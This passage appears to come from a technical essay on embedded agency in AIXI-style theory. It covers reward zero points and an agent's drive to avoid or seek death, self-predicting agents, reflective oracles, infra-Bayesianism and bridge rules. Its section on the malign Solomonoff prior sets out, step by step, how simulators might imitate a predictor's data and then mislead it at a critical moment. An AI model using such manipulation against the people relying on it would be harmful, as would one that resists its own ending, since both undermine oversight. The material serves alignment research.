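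This makes the zero point of the reward scale matter, because death is worth 0. Suppose an agent has ten steps left and can either earn 0.4 on each of them or die at once. Living is worth 4, so the agent prefers to live. Subtracting 1 from every reward would normally not change an agent's choices, but here it makes living worth −6 while dying is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are positive and seeks it when they are negative.

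They tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safeguard, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was capable enough. They concede that such an agent could also be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

An agent that does not know its environment can also come to underestimate its risk of dying. For example, one hypothesis might give it a 1 per cent chance of dying at each step, while another makes the same predictions about percepts but with no risk of death. If the agent survives 500 steps, the evidence favours the safe hypothesis by 1/0.99^500, or about 150 to 1. Only dying would have been evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues proved that, in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on the path it is following approaches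 zero, whatever the true risk.

This need not make AIXI careless about every danger. If one action is safe and another leads over a cliff, an agent that always takes the safe action gets no evidence about the cliff and can go on believing that the fall would kill it. But a robot that works close to the edge and happens to survive becomes more confident with every step.

In Bensinger's dialogue, the critic of AIXI says that AIXI implicitly rules out its own death, and the defender proposes adding a special output symbol for death. Martin and colleagues interpret the standard definition as already containing an equivalent. This makes it easier for AIXI to represent an anvil that kills it than one that only damages it, because a program can stop printing percepts when the anvil lands but cannot represent an agent that survives and chooses differently.

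### Sequences of choices

An agent that was part of the world could treat its own actions as events with causes and as evidence about those causes. EDT and CDT disagree about how to use such evidence when making a single choice. Everitt and colleagues extended both theories to an agent that acts repeatedly. In their model, the world has a hidden state that may influence the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent therefore has probabilities for its own future actions, which AIXI's hypotheses do not provide.

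"Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory" describes two natural ways to extend evidential decision theory to an agent that acts repeatedly. The agent can treat only its next action as evidence about the hidden state, or it can also include the later actions it plans. Causal decision theory has only one natural extension, in which the agent learns about the hidden state from its past actions but gets no evidence about it from imagining an intervention that sets a future action.

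The two versions of EDT choose differently in an extension of the story about the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later come across a kitten. If the agent counts its plans as evidence, its intention not to pet any kitten suggests that it is healthy, so it doesn't see the doctor. If it counts only its next action, it lacks that evidence when it decides about the doctor, so it sees the doctor.

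Everitt and colleagues also give two variants of Newcomb's problem. In one, before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that charges it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In the other, it can look into the opaque box before choosing.

| Rule | Parasite and doctor | Contract | Looking into the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, next action only | Sees the doctor, doesn't pet | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Doesn't look, takes one box |
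| EDT, whole plan | Doesn't see the doctor, doesn't pet | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Doesn't look, takes one box |
| CDT | Sees the doctor, pets | Signs, takes one box | Doesn't care, takes both boxes |

In Newcomb's problem, a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) signs the contract because it makes taking both boxes a losing move, and the predictor will foresee that they will take only one. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) would take one box without the contract. They refuse to look inside the opaque box before choosing because they would take both boxes once they knew what was inside, and a predictor who expected that would leave the opaque box empty.

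Everitt and colleagues judge a decision rule by how much utility an agent gets from following it, so they conclude that CDT does badly in the Newcomb cases and EDT in the parasite cases. They add that neither rule fully treats the agent as part of the world. Suppose two copies of a program play a game in which each must cooperate or defect. The copies are certain to make the same choice, but neither choice causes the other, so the causal graph leaves out the connection. The model must also give every action a positive probability to avoid dividing by zero. The agent's policy is deterministic, so the model's description of the agent is always slightly wrong.

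### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to treat AIXI's actions as part of the world is to make it predict them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It applies the Solomonoff prior to its whole history, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on, so each hypothesis is a program that prints both actions and percepts. To evaluate an action, the agent supposes it comes next and calculates which percepts would follow. Programs that predicted the action gain weight, so the action is evidence about the world, as it is in the first version of sequential EDT.

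Researchers had usually assumed, but not proved, that this would not work. Wyeth and Hutter examined one of the simplest possible environments, in which each action is 0 or 1 and the percept repeats it. Ordinary AIXI is certain to learn this environment, because the program "copy the action" has a fixed positive weight in its mixture and predicts every percept correctly whatever the agent does. In joint AIXI's mixture, "copy the action" is not a complete hypothesis, because a program has to print the actions as well.

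Wyeth and Hutter used an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that, for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never properly learns to expect the echo. Its probability for the correct percept keeps falling below some level less than one. If that level is 0.9, a hundred such drops reduce the probability of the whole series of echoes to less than one in 37,000, and further drops bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Ordinary AIXI's probability for the same series never falls below the weight of the copying program.

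Normalization removes the problem by dividing each of joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol by their sum, so that they add up to one. The normalized version learns the echo world whatever the actions are. It also learns every other deterministic environment in AIXI's class, as long as the percepts never stop.

Normalization would not help if joint AIXI kept expecting the wrong symbol, because it leaves the ratio between the two symbols' probabilities unchanged. Since the two results show that it does help, the lost probability must belong to programs that print the history so far and then stop. Martin and colleagues interpret this as joint AIXI continuing to give a substantial probability to its own death, in a world that only repeats its actions.

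Nobody knows whether the normalized version also learns environments with random percepts. Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely. One difficulty is that a program can gain weight by predicting the agent's actions well, even if it is slightly wrong about the percepts. The theorem about deterministic environments gives no limit on how long learning takes, whereas Solomonoff's theorem limits the total error.

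The negative result is also limited, because it rules out only a guarantee that covers every sequence of actions. Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can generate, so realizability fails, and Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about which actions it will take. They therefore considered the worst case, as if an opponent were choosing the actions. A working agent would choose its own actions and might never produce a harmful sequence, so the theorem leaves open whether joint AIXI would do well in practice. Reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that allow an agent's hypotheses to include the agent itself, would restore realizability.

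### An agent made entirely of its environment

Orseau and Ring remove the boundary in two stages. In the first, the environment contains the agent's program and memory, but a separate machine still runs the program. At each step the program outputs a replacement for itself, which the environment may leave unchanged, alter or delete.

Because the environment can read the agent's program, no agent can have a guarantee like Inq's, which covers every computable environment. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

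In the second stage, the environment runs the program too, so the agent gets only as much time and memory as the environment provides. The value of a history is then

V(π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ ∣ π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁, …, πₜ) + V(π₁, …, πₜ)]

The sum runs over the possible contents πₜ of the agent's part of the world at step t. The distribution ρ describes how the world develops, u is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The formula no longer contains actions or observations. The only choice left is the initial program π₁, which the programmers select from all programs up to a certain length.

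Orseau and Ring give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent begins as a square of cells that contains a particular pattern, its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy it. The best initial square is the one whose heart has the longest expected lifetime, perhaps because the cells around the heart detect gliders and move the heart out of their way. The agent may drift across the grid, and after a few steps there may be no clear boundary between it and its surroundings.

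This theory can represent the anvil, the heat and the radiation because they are all part of ρ. But it specifies very little about ρ. Soares objects that the programmers must supply a distribution that already expresses their beliefs about the world, so the theory does not explain how an agent inside the world should form such beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory that assumes so little. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that they "greatly lack insight" into ρ. Their formula defines the best initial program but gives the programmers no method for finding it.

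## An agent that must fit inside the world it models

A Bayesian agent that is part of its world, as in Orseau and Ring's theory, needs some hypotheses that describe itself. AIXI has no hypotheses that describe itself or a second AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers.

### How hard AIXI is to compute

Some uncomputable quantities can still be approximated. A quantity is limit computable if a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, although there may be no way to tell when it has settled. The Solomonoff prior's forecasts are limit computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues that an ideal agent should be too, because an ordinary computer cannot even approximate anything that is not limit computable.

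AIXI with an infinite horizon provably fails this test, for two reasons. First, when two actions have exactly the same value, a program's estimates of those values get closer and closer, but which estimate is higher may keep changing forever, so that the program never settles on an action. Second, Hutter's original definition of value counts only futures in which the percepts never stop, and even a program that can revise its guesses forever cannot calculate the probability of those futures.

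Leike and Hutter fixed both faults. Their version counts rewards as they arrive, whether or not the percepts later stop. It also accepts any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. If the margin is 0.01, a program can keep its current choice until its estimate for another action is more than 0.005 higher. As the estimates converge, the program eventually stops switching. This agent is limit computable but still not computable.

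AIXI's environments are all easier to compute than AIXI itself, since an ordinary program with coin tosses as input can generate any of them. Putnam's argument against computable predictors suggests that such a gap is hard to avoid. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, which is impossible if the environment contains an agent just like it.

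### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two agents each show one side of a coin at the same moment.

| | Second agent shows heads | Second agent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| First agent shows heads | First agent wins | Second agent wins |
| First agent shows tails | Second agent wins | First agent wins |

An agent with enough computing power could run its opponent's program and respond to the result. But if both agents try this, each simulates the other simulating it, without end, and neither ever shows a coin. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups holds poison by reasoning about what his opponent expects him to think.

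Faster computers would not let both agents predict each other's choices. Suppose each agent knew which side the other would show. The first would show the same side and the second would show the opposite side, so the coins would have to both match and differ. The agents can have correct beliefs about each other only if they randomize. If both toss fair coins, each can know the other's probabilities exactly. Neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, so game theorists call this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

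In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian agents in an infinitely repeated game come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Meeting this condition requires a set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

Leike and colleagues give a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player scores more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in their set cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The set also includes a strategy with no fixed round, which defects only in response to a defection. If an agent expects its opponent to use a strategy from this set, it does best to cooperate until a defection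 seems likely soon and then defect, which is also a strategy in the set.

Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, breaks this property. A player can now do better by resuming cooperation after a defection, which none of the original strategies does. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that avoids this failure.

### Reflective oracles

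In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed giving every agent access to the same hypothetical device, a reflective oracle. One can ask it about any program T, any input x and any fraction p:

*When T runs on x, with access to this oracle, is the probability that it prints 1 greater than p?*

The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. Some programs may run forever without printing anything, so their probabilities of printing 1 and 0 add up to less than one. The oracle may then divide the missing probability between 1 and 0 in any proportion, as long as its answers are consistent.

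An agent can use the oracle to predict an opponent without simulating it, which stops the regress of programs running one another. The agent asks whether the probability of a given move is above 1/2, then asks about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. Ten questions give the probability to within about one part in a thousand.

But a program can also query the oracle about itself. Suppose a program asks whether it will print 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never prints 1, and if the oracle always answers no, the program always prints 1, so both answers are wrong. The oracle therefore has to answer yes half the time. The program then prints 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, the one case in which the rules allow a random answer. If the threshold is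 0.7, the oracle has to answer yes 30 per cent of the time, so that the program prints 1 with a probability of 0.7.

### Why a consistent oracle exists

Let q be the probability that the oracle says yes to the program that asks about 1/2. The program then prints 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below 1/2, the oracle must answer yes, so q would have to be 1, and if q is above 1/2, it would have to be 0. At exactly 1/2, the rules allow any value, so q = 1/2 is the only consistent choice. A graph of the required value against the actual one stays at 1 until q = 1/2, drops vertically to 0, and stays there. It crosses the diagonal, where the two values are equal, on the vertical part. If the oracle could not randomize, the vertical part would be missing and no value of q would satisfy the rules.

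The full proof applies the same idea to all questions at once. A candidate oracle assigns a probability of "yes" to every possible question. These probabilities affect how the programs behave, which determines the answers the rules allow. Each candidate therefore leads to a set of permitted oracles. A theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that some candidate belongs to its own permitted set. The theorem requires any mixture of two permitted oracles to be permitted too, which is true here because the oracle may randomize.

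This proof shows that an oracle exists without constructing one, but Leike and colleagues found an algorithm that approaches one. At stage k, the algorithm assigns approximate answers to the first k questions and runs the programs for k steps. If the answers already break a rule, it goes back and tries others. Each stage has only finitely many options, and a consistent oracle exists, so the algorithm eventually stops revising its answer to any given question. The resulting oracle is limit computable. Reflective oracles answer questions about what programs print, but they are too weak to solve the halting problem because their random answers hide the information needed to solve it.

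### Agents in their own hypothesis class

A Bayesian agent with a reflective oracle can use a hypothesis class containing every environment that a program with access to that oracle can generate. Leike and colleagues proved that the agent's mixture of these environments is also in the class, and that a program with the oracle can choose the best action.

To choose between actions α and β, whose values V(α) and V(β) lie between 0 and 1, the agent considers a program that prints 1 with probability

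[V(α) − V(β) + 1] / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle says yes and the agent chooses α. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but then either action will do. Ties, which helped to make AIXI so hard to compute, are no longer a problem.

The class therefore includes worlds that contain other agents of the same kind. If these agents know that they are playing matching pennies, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies, so they approach an equilibrium. If they also care mostly about the current round, each shows heads about half the time, even without a rule for randomizing, because showing heads and showing tails come to have the same value.

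If the agents do not know the game, having the truth among their hypotheses does not guarantee that they will play well. Suppose the first agent repeats heads, heads, tails while the second always shows heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds. The second could win every round by showing the opposite of the first agent's pattern, but if both have suitable dogmatic priors, each expects disaster if it changes its strategy, so neither does. Agents that use Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this problem, and in any computable game, the probability that each is playing an almost optimal response approaches one. However, exploring can also lead them into traps that caution would help them avoid.

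Wyeth and colleagues extended the construction to more than two actions and gave the first full proof that it meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. They also explained why an impossibility result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young does not apply to it. Foster and Young add a small random number to each payoff. Two actions then almost never have exactly the same value, so rational agents do not randomize and cannot all predict one another. But a random real number is almost certain to be uncomputable, even with the oracle, so such payoffs fall outside the class. For payoffs within the class, the oracle can divide the probability missing from programs that never halt so that the actions' values tie exactly.

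This solution is rather artificial. There are many reflective oracles, which divide the missing probability in different ways, and the theorems require all the agents to use the same one. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate agents but more reasonable for an agent predicting itself.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones from its past behaviour, instead of taking them for granted as AIXI does. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's own strategy belonged to the class of strategies it considered, but gave no example of such a class. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one using reflective oracles.

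In July 2025, Wyeth described a related agent, self-reflective AIXI. Like joint AIXI, it uses one prior for its whole history of actions and percepts, but a reflective oracle restores realizability.

Self-reflective AIXI can also learn that its hardware is unreliable. In the robot and valve example, it would learn to stay out of the room, and unlike hardened AIXI, it would not need to recompute its past choices.

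But an agent that can doubt its future actions may doubt them without good reason. In a case called "sink or swim", an agent can stay where it is or jump into the water to reach another island. It swims well and would certainly swim if it jumped in. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI would jump, because it assumes that it will choose to swim. Self-reflective AIXI stays if it thinks there is less than a 50 per cent chance that it will swim, and while it stays, it gets no evidence that it would.

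Wyeth tried to solve the problem by proving that the agent acts almost optimally if it has enough self-trust, meaning confidence that it will keep following its own rule. Wyeth has since added a notice that the theorem is "currently broken" and is probably false as stated. The agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not expect to take, which the proof does not account for.

In "sink or swim", for example, the agent may be 99.9 per cent confident that it follows its rule and that the rule requires it to stay. When it considers jumping, it has to set that hypothesis aside, because under it the agent would not jump. The hypotheses that make up the remaining 0.1 per cent then determine what it expects to happen in the water. If they predict that it will sink, it stays, and its confidence in its rule turns out to be correct, which is the same trap as in the five-and-ten problem.

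In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues published a more general theory of agents that predict themselves together with the rest of the world. These agents treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose, as evidential decision theory recommends. A Solomonoff prior encourages this because it gives more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions. Describing two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, while describing one such agent and a copy takes little more than 1,000, so worlds with copies start with far more weight.

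This can lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability r, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3r and defecting has an expected payoff of r + 5(1 − r). Cooperating is better if r is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

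Meulemans and colleagues show that their agents can use reflective oracles. They also offer a different oracle, which answers questions only about the agents' shared prediction model and doesn't have to assign outputs to programs that never print anything. However, this oracle requires all the agents to have the same prior, and each agent can ask only a limited number of questions before acting, so it can plan only approximately and a finite number of steps ahead.

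If the agents plan steadily further ahead and more accurately, they approach an equilibrium in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. But an agent's beliefs about actions it never tries may still be wrong. If an agent always plans the same number of steps ahead, some choices of universal machine give it a prior that keeps it from ever responding almost optimally to its beliefs. This limitation applies to Self-AIXI, which plans only one step ahead.

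Kim and Lee report a proof that Self-AIXI comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour without the extra assumption about untried actions that its designers needed. The two results can both be right only if they concern different versions of the agent or different standards of optimality. Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, uses constant random exploration, which would make an agent on the island occasionally jump into the water and discover that it can swim.

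### Unlimited computation

All these agents still need unlimited computation. A computer can approximate a limit-computable oracle, but whenever it stops, some of its answers may be wrong, and it cannot determine which.

A physical agent also has limited memory. If the rest of the world holds 1,000 more bits of information than the agent can store, each state of the agent's memory has to represent about 10^301 states of the world on average. Simple laws can make the description of a world much shorter, but the agent would still need time to work out what they imply, and the world would keep changing in the meantime.

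Wyeth acknowledges that a theory of unbounded agents inside a bounded universe may be a "theory of nothing", because no such agent can exist. The theory could be read as describing what happens as computing power grows, but the result may depend on whether the agent's power grows faster than that of its surroundings. The theory also cannot explain when an agent should use a calculator or a notepad, since an unbounded agent such as AIXI would never need one.

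Alternatively, the agent could assign probabilities to the results of calculations it has not finished. According to Wyeth, the best current proposals for this outperform every fast method but take exponential time. Wyeth sees more promise in infra-Bayesianism, which does not require the agent to have a probability for everything.

### Sets of probabilities and worst-case choice

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, builds on older work about imprecise probabilities. In place of a single distribution, a hypothesis is a credal set C, a set of distributions that includes every mixture of its members and has no missing edges. The agent gives each act a the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set allows, and chooses the act with the highest result:

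W(a) = min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) × u(a, s)

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates the rule with two urns. One holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other holds them in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because if red is less likely than 50 per cent in the second urn, black must be more likely. But if the agent's set includes every probability of red from 30 to 70 per cent, then under the rule a bet that pays $100 is worth $30 on either colour in the second urn and $50 in the first. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that the rule follows from natural axioms about preferences, as expected utility does in Savage's theory.

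An agent inside a large world benefits from hypotheses that can leave most of that world undescribed. Suppose every second symbol in a sequence is 0, and the other symbols come from a source that no program can predict. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities for all the symbols, so every computable one is wrong. The set of all distributions in which every second symbol is 0 contains the true one and takes only a few words to describe. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) uses hypotheses that predict the results of only one recommended action in each situation. These hypotheses set a lower limit on a combination of the expected reward and the value of what comes next, and leave the results of all other actions open.

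This makes the realizability condition much weaker but does not remove it. The true environment only has to fit one of the agent's sets.

In matching pennies, an agent that wins when the coins match might face an opponent too complex for it to model. If the agent considers every strategy the opponent could use, the worst result of always showing heads is that it never wins. Tossing a fair coin wins half the time whatever the opponent does, provided the opponent cannot see the toss in advance, so the agent tosses a coin.

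Now suppose that in every round the opponent shows heads with a probability of at least 70 per cent, given what has happened so far. If one of the agent's hypotheses describes this, the agent can learn to show heads and win at least 70 per cent of the rounds. But the opponent may also follow a hidden pattern that would let a better predictor win every round. The theory still guarantees the agent only about 70 per cent, because it measures the agent against the worst case that the true hypothesis allows. A hypothesis that allows anything is always true, but its worst case is often too weak to give a useful guarantee. As *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* points out, this worst-case standard is easier to meet than doing as well as the best hypothesis in hindsight.

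Learning from evidence also takes more than a set of probability distributions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) adds an offset to each distribution. The offset records the utility that the agent's plan would have produced in situations that observation has ruled out, weighted by their probability. If a distribution gave such a situation a probability of 30 per cent, and the plan would have produced a utility of 10 there, the offset is 3. Without the offset, a different distribution could become the worst case after each observation, and the agent might abandon a plan it had good reason to make. A further development, infra-Bayesian physicalism, also removes the fixed channels between agent and world.

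### Wolpert's limits

In *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), David Wolpert asked what any device could predict about a universe that contains it. He defined a device very broadly, as anything with a setup, which includes the question someone asks it, and a yes-or-no answer. A device can infer something if, for every yes-or-no question about that thing, some setup guarantees the right answer in every possible history of the universe that includes that setup.

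No device can infer everything in this sense, because none can correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?" Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot each infer the other's answers if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. If each could infer the other's, then, as in matching pennies, some setup of the first device would guarantee that its answer matches the second's, and some setup of the second would guarantee that its answer differs from the first's. In a history that includes both setups, the two answers would have to be both the same and different. A universe can therefore contain at most one device that can infer the answers of all the others.

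The proof does not involve computation, so the theorem would still hold for an agent with infinite memory or a device that solves the halting problem. It also holds whether the laws of physics are deterministic or random, classical or quantum, provided the setups can occur in any combination. In a superdeterministic world, the laws might rule out the combination the proof relies on, in which case the theorem would not apply.

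Reflective oracles do not contradict Wolpert's theorem, because they provide probabilities and not guaranteed answers. Two agents with a reflective oracle can know that each will show heads with probability exactly 1/2, but each still guesses the other's next move correctly only half the time. The theorem also allows devices to predict each other well on most questions, since it rules out only a guarantee of correct answers to all of them.

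## Finding the agent in a physical description

Wolpert's definition of a device specifies which features of the universe count as the device's question and answer. The laws of physics describe how particles and fields change, but they do not label the voltages in a robot's camera as an agent's observations. To predict its observations from physics, an agent therefore needs a bridge rule, which specifies where in the universe to look and how to translate what is there into observations. If the agent acts, the rule must also translate its commands into physical events, such as currents in a motor.

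### The cost of a bridge rule

In Solomonoff's theory, a program that predicts the agent's data by simulating a universe must also include a bridge rule, which extracts that data from the simulation. Each bit of the rule lowers the program's weight. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so singling out one cubic metre without any shortcut takes about 268 bits. Singling out one second of the universe's history takes another 59. The program must then describe how to turn the state of a camera chip into a string of symbols.

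Suppose the laws and starting conditions take 1,000 bits and the bridge rule takes 400. A rival program of 1,200 bits that prints the same data then starts out 2^200 (about 10^60) times as probable. No observation changes this ratio as long as the two programs agree. If they agree forever, the agent predicts correctly whichever one it favours. But if the rival's output starts to differ next Tuesday, the agent will be almost certain of a false prediction that day.

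One reply is that 400 bits is very little. In a deterministic world, a true hypothesis of 1,400 bits limits the agent to 1,400 wrong guesses, and a camera supplies far more data than that every second. However, this limits only the number of mistakes, not their severity, and in a world with traps a single mistake may do permanent harm. For an agent that acts, longer hypotheses can also take exponentially longer to learn. If the agent gets a reward only for entering the right password, each extra bit in the password doubles the number of passwords it may have to try.

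Bridge rules also give the agent's own point of view a strange importance. "Every pixel is black" is a very short description of an observation, so a hypothesis on which the laws of physics change as soon as that happens is only slightly longer than the ordinary laws with the same bridge rule. If the exception adds 30 bits, the agent initially assigns a probability of about one in a billion to the hypothesis that covering its camera will change a constant of nature. A law that mentioned only particles and fields would need hundreds of bits to pick out that camera, which would make such a hypothesis far less probable.

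AIXI also cannot treat its own existence as evidence. The theory of evolution explains why creatures with eyes and brains exist, and most people would count this in the theory's favour. AIXI assumes from the start that it exists and receives data, so a theory gains no probability by explaining this. Before receiving any data, AIXI assigns about the same probability to its data coming from a clump of dust as from a robot, because locating either one takes about the same number of bits.

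### Simulators who imitate the data

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how a shorter rival program could arise. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life may evolve in some of these. Suppose that a civilization in one of them discovers how simple its physics is. It may realize that anyone elsewhere who uses the Solomonoff prior gives its universe some weight as a source of data. It could then try to influence those people:

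1. It works out which predictors in other universes use the prior to make important decisions.
2. It simulates one of these predictors to find out what data the predictor receives.
3. It writes the same data in a part of its own universe that a short program would be likely to read.
4. The program that simulates this universe and reads that part now predicts the data correctly, so it keeps its weight while other programs fail.
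5. At an important moment, the civilization writes something else, to make the predictor's owner act as it wishes.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that many of the programs in the prior contain agents with preferences, and that these agents will try to influence the prior and will be able to.

The simulators' program can be shorter than the direct one because they imitate only predictors whose decisions matter. The direct hypothesis has to distinguish one camera from every star and dust cloud. With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

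| Part of the description | Direct hypothesis | Simulators' universe |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Where to read the data | 400 bits | 100 bits |
| Which of 2^90 important predictors the simulators imitate | None | 90 bits |
| A one in 1,000 chance that they try | None | 10 bits |
| Total | 1,400 bits | 1,200 bits |

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a different version from Wei Dai, in which both universes have the same laws and the simulators build a trillion copies of our planet. Locating one copy in their universe takes about as many bits as locating the original in ours, so the copies together outweigh the original by about a trillion to one. After interfering with a copy, the simulators can stop it and replace it with a duplicate of an untouched one, so the copies need not lose weight as time passes without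 interference. Dai's version assumes that civilizations like ours fairly often go on to build such simulations.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* gives an argument that doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior. If simulators are interested in rare, important decisions, they may simulate millions of them for every real one. Anyone about to make such a decision then has some reason to think they are in a simulation, whatever prior they use.

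If that were the whole argument, the prior would not be mistaken, because everyone should take the possibility equally seriously. *Changing my mind* started from this view and came to reject it. People know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, so they are not surprised that their data come from a sensor attached to a brain or a computer. Solomonoff induction does not start with this knowledge, so it would assign a low prior probability to getting its data from inside a robot, and simulators who care only about predictors would explain why it does. The essay compares this to arguing that because you are a thinking being and not a rock, a thinking creator must have wanted you to exist.

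### Could the simulators succeed?

The inhabitants of a simulated universe cannot see which of its features the program prints. In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic of Christiano's argument imagines a machine with ten internal states that reads three tapes, each showing 0 or 1, which makes 80 possible situations. In each situation the machine may print 0, 1 or nothing, so there are 3^80 possible printing rules, or about 10^38. The inhabitants can observe nothing that favours one rule over another, so they can do no better than chance at guessing the rule, however intelligent they are.

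Christiano replies that none of these simple rules would print the data from a camera on Earth either, since that would take a much longer rule. Among longer rules, he expects that far more would pick up a signal designed to stand out than would pick up one particular camera. The civilization could also use many signals at once, for example in the highest-energy collisions in its universe and in star-sized patterns of matter. This answers the point about chance well, because the civilization only has to do better than the camera. But nobody has counted the rules, and Christiano's confidence rests on intuition.

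Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits the damage that simulators could do, because a program loses weight when it makes a confident false prediction. Suppose that the simulators' programs start with 2^200 times the weight of the true hypothesis, and that half of their remaining weight goes into each false prediction. They can then make the agent about 50 per cent confident of something false about 200 times before their weight falls to that of the true hypothesis. That number of errors is negligible over a long enough period, but it could be disastrous if the simulators choose when the errors occur. The theorem also does not cover an agent whose actions affect its data.

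*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different problem. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so a civilization in a computable universe can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. It could only study people who use a computable approximation. But a practical approximation would probably favour fast programs, and a program that must simulate billions of years of history and countless irrelevant galaxies before it prints anything is extremely slow. The civilization might therefore have little influence on the approximations it can study, even though it could influence the true prior.

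One commenter answers that manipulating a process does not require reproducing it. An expert on a government panel can guess what will impress the government without building a copy of it. The author responds that small errors in an approximation sometimes change the outcome completely, as the thin layer of slow air next to a wing changes how the whole wing behaves. Neither side has a calculation to show which comparison is right.

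*Changing my mind* lists further requirements. The simulators' universe has to be simple, and life has to evolve there fairly early, because specifying a very late time takes extra bits. Its inhabitants need enormous computing power and a strong interest in other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rival simulators. The essay finds no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". That guess seems reasonable, but it is hard to be confident in it because the answer depends on the difference between two description lengths that nobody can calculate. An error of 30 bits in either would change the odds by a factor of about a billion.

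### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel responded to these problems with infra-Bayesian physicalism, which has no separate bridge rules. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about what every program would output and what state the physical universe is in, and does not start from a stream of data. One hypothesis may describe the universe in terms of particles and another in terms of a quantum wave function. A hypothesis also connects program outputs to physical states, and may imply, for example, that a calculator's display shows 63 only if the program for multiplying 7 by 9 outputs 63.

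A procedure called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if a different output from that program would have made the universe's physical state impossible. A simple example has a program that outputs either 0 or 1 and a universe that contains only a lamp, which is on.

| Hypothesis | Outputs compatible with the lamp being on | Does the universe have to be running the program? |
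|---|---|---|
| The lamp is on if and only if the program outputs 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The lamp has nothing to do with the program | 0 or 1 | No |

The agent's source code is one of the programs. The agent finds itself in the universe by asking on which inputs the universe runs that code, so no hypothesis has to identify a camera. The agent can also take its origins into account. It acts mainly on theories that make its existence likely, because its choices have more influence if the universe is likely to run its code.

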